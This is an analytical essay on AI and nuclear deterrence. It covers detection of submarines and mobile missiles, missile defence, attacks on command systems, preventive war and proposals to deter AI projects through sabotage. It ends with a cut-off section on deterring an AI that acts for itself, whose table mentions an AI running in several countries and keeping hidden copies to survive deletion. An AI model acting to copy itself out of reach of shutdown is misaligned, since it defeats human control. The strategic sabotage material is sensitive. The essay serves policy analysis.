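The obvious source for the rival leaders' estimate of π is the superior system, but they couldn't verify its reasoning any better than their opponents could. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI that reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Suppose the system estimates a 99 per cent chance of success, but the leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that its whole analysis is wrong and the strike would fail. Their own estimate is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, and the threshold rises from 2 to about 13.

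That doubt protects the weaker state, but persuasion or years of accurate advice could reduce the doubt. Deterrence can then fail even when the weaker side's weapons are safe. If the leaders wrongly believed that the system had found every submarine, they might attack a country that could still retaliate, and both countries would be devastated.

### Is a race to AGI different?

Tan mainly studies a race to AGI, where there is no threat of retaliation. In this model, π is the chance that the AGI does what its makers want. If it does, whoever deploys it first gets most of the prize. If it doesn't, a catastrophe of size D hits both sides, regardless of who deployed it. A player choosing between going first and letting the rival do so faces the same expected catastrophe either way, so D cancels out. Going first is better than coming second once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), where S is the loser's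 share of the prize.

If I = 1, π = 0.5 and the loser gets nothing, that threshold is 2, however large D is. But if D = 100, deploying the AGI has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 102, as in the nuclear case. When the prize is between 2 and 102, each side would deploy an AGI despite expecting a net loss, because it would expect a larger loss from coming second. Tan calls this the "suicide region". A larger D widens this region, whereas in the nuclear standoff it makes attacking less attractive.

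The contrast depends on the assumption that the winner would dominate the loser completely. A loser with missile submarines that the winner couldn't find would probably keep its territory and its government, which may be most of what it wants. If keeping them counted as 40 per cent of the prize, the threshold for going first would rise from 2 to 10, and the loser would have less reason to treat second place as the end of its independence. The suicide region would still exist, and submarines wouldn't make an unsafe AGI safer.

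Tan therefore assumes an answer to whether a lead in AI would let a state escape retaliation, a question that divides nuclear analysts. Such a state might try to escape it in several ways.

### Submarines under a transparent ocean

Missile submarines are usually the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves, so navies mostly listen for sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles and find every boat at the same time. Winter-Levy says a single boat that escaped could be carrying as many as 200 warheads.

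AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from many kinds of sensor, including sonar, instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellite radar that can sometimes detect a submarine's surface wake. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, together with lasers that could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues add in an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security* (2026), that AI might discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed such a discovery. These would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea.

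Submarine crews can counter many of these methods. They can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their boats near home, where their own forces can protect them, and drones and sensors sent into those waters would be vulnerable to sabotage. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about submarines becoming easy to detect in the oceans could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where hostile navies can't follow.

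Both sides of this debate can cite the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Yet Winter-Levy says even then the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

### Missiles on trucks

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on trucks, which look more exposed to AI. Finding them largely means recognising patterns in more satellite images and intercepted signals than human analysts can read. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a system on. The attacker wouldn't need an exact location. In most public models, it narrows the search to a small area and bombards that area with nuclear warheads, so better tracking reduces both the time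 and the number of warheads needed.

Crews can hide launchers in tunnels, string netting over roads, or build decoys, all of which are cheap and need no advanced AI. They can also move at night and under cloud, but this may soon stop working because the radar satellites Pimpale describes would work in darkness and through cloud. Driving faster enlarges the area an attacker has to search but makes accidents more likely. In a crisis the defender could shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage, but the other side might take that as the start of a war.

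A state with mobile missiles has a stronger case for raising its alert than one that relies on silos, because mobile launchers are safest once an alert has dispersed them. This holds only if the state can disperse them before the rival's strike arrives.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike. If an attack destroyed 98 per cent of the 300 warheads in the earlier example and defences then stopped 95 per cent of the rest, one warhead in 1,000 would get through on average. The chance that none of the 300 got through would rise from 0.2 to 74 per cent.

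Missile defence is physically difficult as well as expensive. Within half an hour of launch, an interceptor has to find and hit a warhead travelling at around 20 times the speed of sound, possibly among decoys that look the same on radar. Winter-Levy cites plans for an American system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's.

Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the cost advantage that missiles have over missile defence. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor needed to stop it costs 10 million, the defence must spend ten times as much as the side building missiles to keep up. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to 100,000 dollars, the defence would have the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating engineering and office work.

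The figures behind this forecast support a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and overheads make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending. Eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also require much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale thinks parts would become much cheaper, because some cost over 100,000 dollars but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. That may be right for specialised components but is less clear for rocket fuel, metal and launch sites.

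Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles. Fearon also suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. If so, missile defence might push a weaker state towards weapons that are easier to lose or steal and harder to control.

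### Cutting off the order to fire

A rival could also block the order to use the weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some states' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Better AI would help little against those bunkers, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them.

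Computer intrusion is more worrying. Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems and the hardest to assess. Its effects would probably be temporary, but a few hours of confusion might give the attacker time to hunt down submarines and trucks. An intruder would need to stay inside the network until the attack, risking discovery, and couldn't test its software there without appearing to start a war.

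Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are old, fairly simple machines with no network connection, so a hacker can't reach them directly. States could disconnect more of the command system from outside networks, and Fearon suggests protecting radio orders with printed tables of random codes. A British submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. None of this would help much if the rival could manipulate the people who give and carry out the orders. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

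### A strike that nobody can rehearse

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of military lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways but would still fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those. They say AI might make a monopoly possible by exposing submarines and mobile launchers, perfecting missile defence, or producing inventions nobody has yet imagined.

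Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would mean "complete dominance", even over a nuclear power. Tiny drones could find and sabotage its weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000 Iraqi soldiers. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so the war shows what a technological lead can do to an army, which Fearon doesn't dispute. Aschenbrenner also cites an Iranian attack in which defenders stopped "99%" of 300 missiles, but if those missiles had been nuclear, the other 1 per cent could have destroyed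 three cities.

Fearon's central objection is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on its real target. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work on the first attempt, against an opponent trying to confuse them. Some limits would also apply to any intelligence. For example, an AI can't predict a submarine's patrol route if the captain chooses it by tossing a coin in private, although it might still detect the submarine afterwards.

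The inability to rehearse is a strong argument, but it applies to some parts of the attack more than others. A navy can test a new sensor on its own submarines and then quietly follow a rival's. A military can practise missile defence against test missiles. But no one can test whether everything would work together in the same hour against an enemy's secret countermeasures. An attacker might therefore know that it could find most submarines but have little idea whether it could find all of them.

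Hendrycks and colleagues list an AI-driven "fog of war machine", which would flood an opponent with false information, among the possible threats to stability. But according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks such deception could help nuclear deterrence hold by helping the weaker side hide its weapons. Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy thinks the task is very hard but isn't sure it is impossible.

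### How good are human guesses?

A believer in superintelligence can reply that people are bad at judging what a far more capable mind could do. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and came up with the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

AI has already proved some forecasters wrong. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory give the example of competitions to predict the shapes of proteins. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that pace, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s, but AlphaFold reached it within a few years. The three also say that no theory can predict what 100,000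 AI agents working together might discover.

Fearon anticipates this reply and compares it to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If a superior system can do anything that physics allows, no defence is worth discussing, and a government would have reason to destroy every AI project it could reach. The comparison is a fair complaint about how people argue, but it doesn't show that such capabilities are impossible.

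The protein example is also a better guide to some military problems than to others. Researchers could check each predicted shape against a laboratory measurement, and AI tends to advance fastest where results are easy to check. A magnetic sensor design is easy to check, unlike a prediction of how a whole war would unfold in its first hour. It therefore seems reasonable to expect surprises in the technology for finding weapons, but to be more sceptical that anyone could be sure of destroying them all.

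Neither side can be sure how capable the rival's AI system is. The rival has to worry that the system is less capable than it appears, and the weaker state has to worry that it is more capable. The rival might put its chance of a successful strike at 60 per cent and decide that is too low to risk, while its frightened opponent puts the chance at 95 per cent.

### Submarines that take decades

The countermeasures help only if the weaker state can adopt them in time. The United States began building the first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. The class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues.

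Planners choose such long timetables assuming that technology will advance at roughly its past rate. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. A submarine built to stay hidden through 40 years of normal progress would be safe for only four. They offer this as an illustration and say that nobody can yet project AI's effect on science. Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so they are not independent warnings.

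The attacker also has to build radar satellites and interceptors, which take years to produce, and rivals can see them being deployed. Winter-Levy thinks software is the greater danger, because a state might suddenly learn to extract much more from the satellite images and signals it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. A weaker state that didn't notice would remain exposed because it wouldn't know it needed to adapt.

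During such a window, the speed at which the weaker state can adapt matters most. Netting and simple decoys might take weeks and new patrol routes perhaps less, but a new class of submarine takes decades. Generous and colleagues doubt that upgrading existing weapons would be enough and recommend preparing a wide variety of ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed. A weakness that AI found in one would then be less likely to affect the others. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

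### Fear can arrive before the weapon

Warnings that technology would soon end mutual deterrence predate modern AI. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars said in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they repeated the warning 17 years later. No state has tried a disarming strike in that time. Fearon thinks a deliberate attempt would remain unlikely even if AI improved the odds of success, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

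Tan's formula can show why, with one change. It sets the value of waiting at zero, but in a crisis a government may expect to suffer by waiting. If W is that expected loss, the threshold becomes

V* = (I + (1 − π)D − W)/π.

Suppose the stronger state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its frightened opponent will fire first and cause damage of 100, so that W = 10. If the stronger state has an even chance of disarming its opponent, the threshold falls from 102 to 82, still very high. If it has a 90 per cent chance (π = 0.9), the threshold falls from about 12 to about 1. Fear is most dangerous when a disarming strike looks almost possible, even if the strike would in fact fail.

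The weaker state's precautions can increase that fear. It might adopt launch on warning or let more officers order a launch. Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme option, a "dead hand" that fires the arsenal automatically unless someone keeps sending it a signal not to. Each of these also makes an accidental launch more likely, so the stronger state has more to fear from waiting, and W rises again. Pimpale expects states to start shortening their decision times as soon as they believe AI may threaten their weapons, long before anyone finishes building the satellites and interceptors.

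Pruet and colleagues observe that a government is less likely to do anything drastic if it believes it has time to respond. Decoys, netting and a greater variety of weapons can provide that time without making anyone more likely to fire. The weaker state would do best to put them in place before a crisis, because during one its rival could mistake even these measures for preparations to attack.

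## Is it rational to strike before the gap becomes unbridgeable?

A government that cannot make its nuclear weapons safe in time might consider attacking its rival before the rival's AI is ready. Political scientists call this preventive war, which means fighting now because fighting later looks worse. In a pre-emptive strike, by contrast, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike and tries to strike first.

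Preventive war can be rational when a state expects a large, sudden loss of power and the damage from fighting would be small compared with that loss. The damage is rarely that small in a war against a nuclear-armed rival. Most of the recent debate is therefore about a smaller step, sabotaging the rival's AI project, and whether threatening to do so would stabilize the race or start a war.

### Why governments fight when both would gain from a deal

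War destroys things that both sides want, so a bargain that avoids it should leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100. The stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would destroy resources worth 10 on each side. The stronger state can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and the weaker state can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

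Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that rational leaders miss such bargains for essentially two reasons. One is private information. If the stronger state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent, it expects 70 from a war and will turn down an offer of 60 that its opponent considers generous. It could announce the weapon, but a state without one might do the same, and demonstrating the weapon might show the opponent how to defeat it. A superior AI system would make this problem worse, because even its owner might not know how capable it was.

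The other reason is the commitment problem, which is that a state growing stronger may not keep its side of a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that this problem helps explain wars that private information explains badly. After a few years of civil war, the two sides usually know each other's strength, yet many keep fighting. Britain went to war in 1939 after learning more about Hitler's aims and concluding that it could not accommodate them.

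Dominance through AI seems indivisible, since only one state can get there first, but Powell shows that an indivisible prize is not in itself a reason to fight. Two states disputing a province that cannot be split could draw lots for it at odds of 60 to 40, and both would avoid the losses of a war. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand the province over. Two governments could likewise agree to share whatever the first superior AI system produced, but the government that controlled the system might be able to break the agreement at little risk.

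### When does a declining state do better by fighting?

Suppose a state expects to lose power to a rival. Let everything in dispute be worth 1 in total, with a share 1 − δ in the present period and δ in the future. The state's chance of winning a war is p today and will be p′ once the rival's AI is ready. War reduces the state's payoff by c.

If the state fights now, it can expect p − c. If it waits, the most that the rival can give it in the present period is everything in dispute, worth 1 − δ. The rival can promise more for later. But once the rival is strong, it has no reason to hand over more than the state could gain by fighting at that point, which is p′ − c, or nothing if that figure is negative. The state therefore fights now if

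p − c > (1 − δ) + δ·max(0, p′ − c).

The table uses δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5.

| Cost of war (c) | Later chance of winning (p′) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Fight |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Wait |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |

In the first row, the rival could not prevent war even by conceding everything in dispute for now. In the third, the state faces the same collapse in its power but accepts it, because war would cost nearly as much as the state could expect to win.

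The formula assumes that both governments agree on these numbers, that each behaves like a single person who cares only about average results, that one war settles the matter permanently, and that only war can stop the shift in power. Its most questionable assumption is that the rival, once strong, keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting.

Powell's model assumes the opposite. The declining state makes the offers, so it keeps those savings. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the state fights only if

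p(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ[p′(1 − d) + d].

Setting d equal to c gives the same decision in all four rows, but Powell's condition is harder to meet. When c or d is 0.1, the simple formula predicts war if p′ will be below about 0.43, while Powell's predicts war only below about 0.32. Real bargaining would probably fall between the two.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the periods are short, so that nearly all the value lies in the future, Powell's condition for war is met when a state's decline in a single period exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, that limit is 0.11. A state that loses 0.45 in one period far exceeds the limit, but if it loses the same amount in nine steps of 0.05, it stays below the limit each time, and at each step the two sides can find a new bargain that both prefer to war.

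Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They find that the danger of such an attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring decisive military advantages and that whoever gets it first will keep them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, points out that people who advise governments could make war more likely by explaining how powerful AI may become, but also notes that not telling leaders seems crazy to most people.

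Leaders will not know in advance whether the rival's AI will work. Suppose success would cut the state's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.05, failure would change nothing, and war costs 0.1. Under the simple formula, war is rational if the AI has more than a 17 per cent chance of success. Under Powell's version, the threshold is about 40 per cent. Both are below 50 per cent, so a government could have a rational case for attacking a project it expected to fail.

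These limits apply only when the losses from war would be fairly small. If a country's losses would be at least as large as the value of what is in dispute multiplied by its chance of winning, attacking is never rational, however bad the future looks. Between two countries that can destroy each other's cities, the losses may exceed the value of anything in dispute, unless leaders believe that a first strike would prevent retaliation. The theory therefore gives little support to an all-out preventive war against a nuclear power, but more to a limited attack that prevents the shift in power, provided that the attack stays limited.

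The leading state might also strike. Burdette and Demelash consider wars in which a state tries to secure the advantages of AGI for itself, as well as wars to deny them to a rival. A government with the first superior system might attack other projects to preserve its lead, and its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't.

### Why didn't the United States attack during its atomic monopoly?

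From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic weapons, and it knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them. In the theory's terms, the United States was the declining state, because its lead would disappear over time. Several prominent people wanted to use that lead while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, privately suggested threatening to destroy Soviet cities unless Moscow withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany.

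The United States did none of this. The political scientist George Quester later wrote a book about why, *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), and the formula explains part of it. War would have brought serious losses, because the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves force a surrender or seriously impair that advance. The loss of the monopoly also seemed some way off, since American intelligence analysts thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

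The formula leaves out some of the reasons for restraint. Many American leaders expected the public to oppose an unprovoked attack and found it repugnant themselves. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he publicly advocated preventive war.

The United States did not go to war to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons, so a government can lose a great military advantage without fighting to keep it. But this is only one case, and the United States had less to fear than a state facing a superior AI system might, because it would keep its own bombs and its independence after the monopoly ended. The Soviet Union's position was closer to that of a state behind in an AI race. It could not reach the American bomb programme with an attack, so it spied on the programme and built its own bomb.

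*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) starts from the fact that most sudden shifts in military power come from programmes that governments choose to begin. A rival can threaten war to stop such a programme. If the rival would detect the programme, the threat deters the state from starting it, without a war. If the state can hide the programme, it may try to finish in secret, and its rival may attack on mere suspicion. The paper's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Whether threats of sabotage could keep an AI race peaceful depends heavily on whether rivals could detect each other's programmes.

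### Threatening sabotage instead of war

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues described a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate, but sabotage would come before any attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

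The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an earlier version of this idea in 2023. He called for an international treaty to halt advanced AI development, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would threaten sabotage even without a treaty, and could start with much milder steps than bombing.

| Step | What the rival does | Main difficulty |
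| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Watches the project and its staff | The same spying can steal the technology |
| Covert sabotage | Tampers with a training run or damages equipment | Developers can restart from a saved copy |
| Open cyberattack | Disables data centres or their power supply | The victim may answer with force |
| Physical strike | Destroys data centres | It is an attack on the victim's own territory |
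| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | It may become a general war |

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to make this standoff more stable. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they considered intolerable and how they would respond. They would build large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and accept inspections to show that a centre was only running ordinary services. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences and so stay vulnerable to each other.

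In bargaining theory, a vulnerable data centre is a hostage. A state that is pulling ahead cannot credibly promise to use its future power with restraint, but it can leave its AI project where a rival could destroy it. This works only until the project produces a system that can defend itself or copy itself elsewhere. After that, the rival can no longer rely on being able to destroy it, and the leading state again has no credible way to promise restraint.

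In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. These attacks make a strike on a data centre easier to imagine, but they are weak evidence of whether a threat of sabotage could deter an AI project, because the war was already under way and neither host country was trying to build a superior system.

### Could a rival see the danger in time?

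Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would struggle to track each other's progress. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but counting them would miss better algorithms, which can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency understands them, and a government would have to watch many laboratories at many sites. Spying closely enough to judge a project would make the project easy to copy, so its owner would have good reason to treat the spying as an attack.

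Misjudging what a rival is doing could be disastrous. A government that misses a real breakthrough may let its rival become dominant, and one that mistakes a programme to expand cloud computing for a bid for dominance may start an unnecessary war.

Mistakes of the second kind could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is attempting fully automated AI research this year. Spies report an attempt 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 20 per cent of the time when there isn't. The chance that a report is right is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent, so a government that attacked after every report would hit a harmless project about seven times in ten. Some governments could still think an attack worthwhile, because 31 per cent lies between the earlier limits of 17 and 40 per cent. All these numbers are invented.

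Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They add that the largest AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too big and too hot to hide easily underground. This is a good answer to the worry that a rival couldn't find the project, but a weaker one to Arnold, since from the outside a data centre running a chatbot may look much like one designing the next generation of AI. Blaming the race in general also leaves out the effect of the threat itself, since a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects will be under pressure to act on a doubtful report it might otherwise have set aside.

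More openness would help because, under Debs and Monteiro's argument, a threat that can start wars when programmes are secret can prevent wars when programmes are visible. But David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), argues that relying on threats to obtain that openness is circular. A state is supposed to demand inspections by threatening to sabotage projects that cross a line, yet it needs inspections to know whether a project has crossed it. To avoid this, the state would have to threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, which would look much more like blackmail.

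### Where would the line be?

A missile attack is a clear trigger for nuclear retaliation, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help.

Abecassis objects that this line may be too close to the danger. If the recursion moves fast enough, it would be over before rivals could notice it, decide what to do and act. A developer could also approach the line gradually, handing one more part of the research to AI every few months, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. This second objection seems harder to answer, because companies that already rely on coding agents move towards automated research in the normal course of business, whether or not anyone is seeking dominance.

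Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Governments could resolve uncertainties by talking, and mild sabotage would signal that a project had gone too far.

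The comparison with the power grid is less useful than it seems. A country can easily obey a vague warning not to attack someone else's electricity supply, but it would give up money and military strength if it stopped improving its AI, so it has a strong incentive to test how far it can go. Vague lines can still slow a project down, but they are likely to produce disputes about whether a particular model crossed them.

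Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could check such a limit more easily, but governments would have to give up some of the benefits of AI to comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Abecassis later wrote with Aaron Scher and other colleagues, proposes an international halt to dangerous advances.

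### Would sabotage work without starting a war?

Sabotage may only delay an AI project. Developers watch a training run closely, and if someone tampers with it they can go back to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI hardware may be harder to damage in bulk because different organisations run different kinds of equipment, and an operator who notices an attack can switch the power off. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but that in no game so far could spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop development. These few games are weak evidence about what real attacks could do.

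In another essay, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr add that a state gains little by giving in to a threat of sabotage, because stopping its project loses it much the same thing as having the project destroyed. Suppose finishing the project is worth 100, sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of preventing that, and continuing brings other losses of 10. Continuing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, while stopping is worth 0, so the state continues. To make it stop, its rivals would have to make sabotage more reliable or threaten a further punishment.

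Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. Sabotage could push a state away from its riskiest methods, and protecting against it would use up money and staff. A state that ignored several warnings would also reveal how determined it was. These are real benefits, but they only slow a race, whereas the original proposal's central claim was that no power would dare make an outright bid for dominance.

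More damaging sabotage carries a greater risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre would be more provocative. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

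An attacker can accept only a small risk of escalation. Suppose it assigns a loss of 100 to a rival's dominance and a loss of 500 to a nuclear war. If sabotage lowers the chance of dominance from 50 to 30 per cent, it reduces the expected loss by 20, so it makes sense only if the chance of starting a war is below 4 per cent. If sabotage merely delays the project and lowers the chance of dominance by 5 percentage points, the limit is 1 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a rival may believe a threat to tamper with software but not a threat to bomb data centres.

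Hendrycks and Khoja say that the critics are treating self-defence as aggression. They argue that a state pursuing total dominance has already committed something close to an act of war, and that governments will come to accept sabotage as a reasonable response. They may be right about future norms, but the sabotaged state might still retaliate, because its leaders would be judging an attack on their own country.

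In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims about the United States and China. Delaney thinks there is roughly a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, Delaney estimates a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay the American project by six months or more. If that happened, Delaney estimates a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

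The figures are personal judgements, but they show which disagreements matter. The first claim fails if nuclear weapons would protect China anyway, as Fearon expects. It could also fail if Chinese leaders were content to copy American advances. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that they might let the United States win the race because they believed China would put the technology to better use. They would then want to steal American research rather than destroy it.

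Theft might even make war less likely, because a rival that can run a stolen model falls less far behind and has less reason to attack. One defence of MAIM, posted in reply to Wildeford and Delaney, counts theft as a form of sabotage for this reason. But theft leaves the rival with an equally dangerous system, and a country with far fewer chips might still fall behind.

### Resilience instead of threats

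By 2026 some of MAIM's critics had developed an alternative. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so neither the United States nor China will face a single moment when it must attack or submit. They could promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, they would make their data centres, infrastructure and societies hard to cripple.

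*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War, when nuclear rivals became less afraid of a surprise attack once they could survive one. A state that expects to survive whatever a rival's AI can do has less reason to strike before that AI is ready.

Powell's arithmetic supports this approach if power shifts gradually, because governments can negotiate a new bargain at each of the nine small losses. But this depends on how much power shifts before governments can notice and negotiate. If automated research compressed the nine steps into a few weeks, they would amount to one large loss. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not yet see a moment of sudden disadvantage approaching, but acknowledges that a single clear threshold could change this.

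Mutual promises not to attack would face the usual commitment problem, and Mazarr does not expect them to be enough. Resilience measures such as backup power stations are more dependable because they work whatever the rival intends.

The two strategies conflict over how well to protect AI projects. MAIM would leave data centres exposed so that no state can safely bid for dominance, while Mazarr would disperse, conceal and defend them so that nobody is tempted to attack. If progress is gradual, protection seems the better choice, because it removes an easy target and neither side loses much by waiting. But if one country could pull far ahead in a few months, its rival might see new defences around the leader's data centres as the last warning before the gap became permanent, and attack before they were finished. A government that wants to protect its data centres would be safer doing so early,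 while the two countries' systems are still close in capability.

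## Can an AI that acts for itself be deterred or bargained with?

An AI that acts for itself has no government behind it, so nobody can overthrow its leaders or ruin its economy. It may still want things that people control, and as long as it does, they can threaten it or offer it a deal. That leverage is probably greatest before the AI becomes superior, which is also when both sides have the most reason to strike first. The evidence consists of bargaining theory, simple games and a few exercises.

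### What could people threaten or offer?

An AI may have no population, territory or leaders to protect, and what it might value instead is a matter of guesswork.

| What the AI may value | Possible threat | Possible offer | Why it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing hardware | Seize or destroy data centres | Guaranteed capacity | The AI may already run in several countries |
| Electricity | Cut the supply | A protected supply | Homes and hospitals may share the same grid |
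| Its copies | Delete them | Preserve some, even after a shutdown | One hidden copy could make more |
| Its goals | Obstruct them | Help with some of them | People may not know what they are |
| Human cooperation | Strikes and boycotts | Trade, repairs, new chips | It matters less as robots improve |

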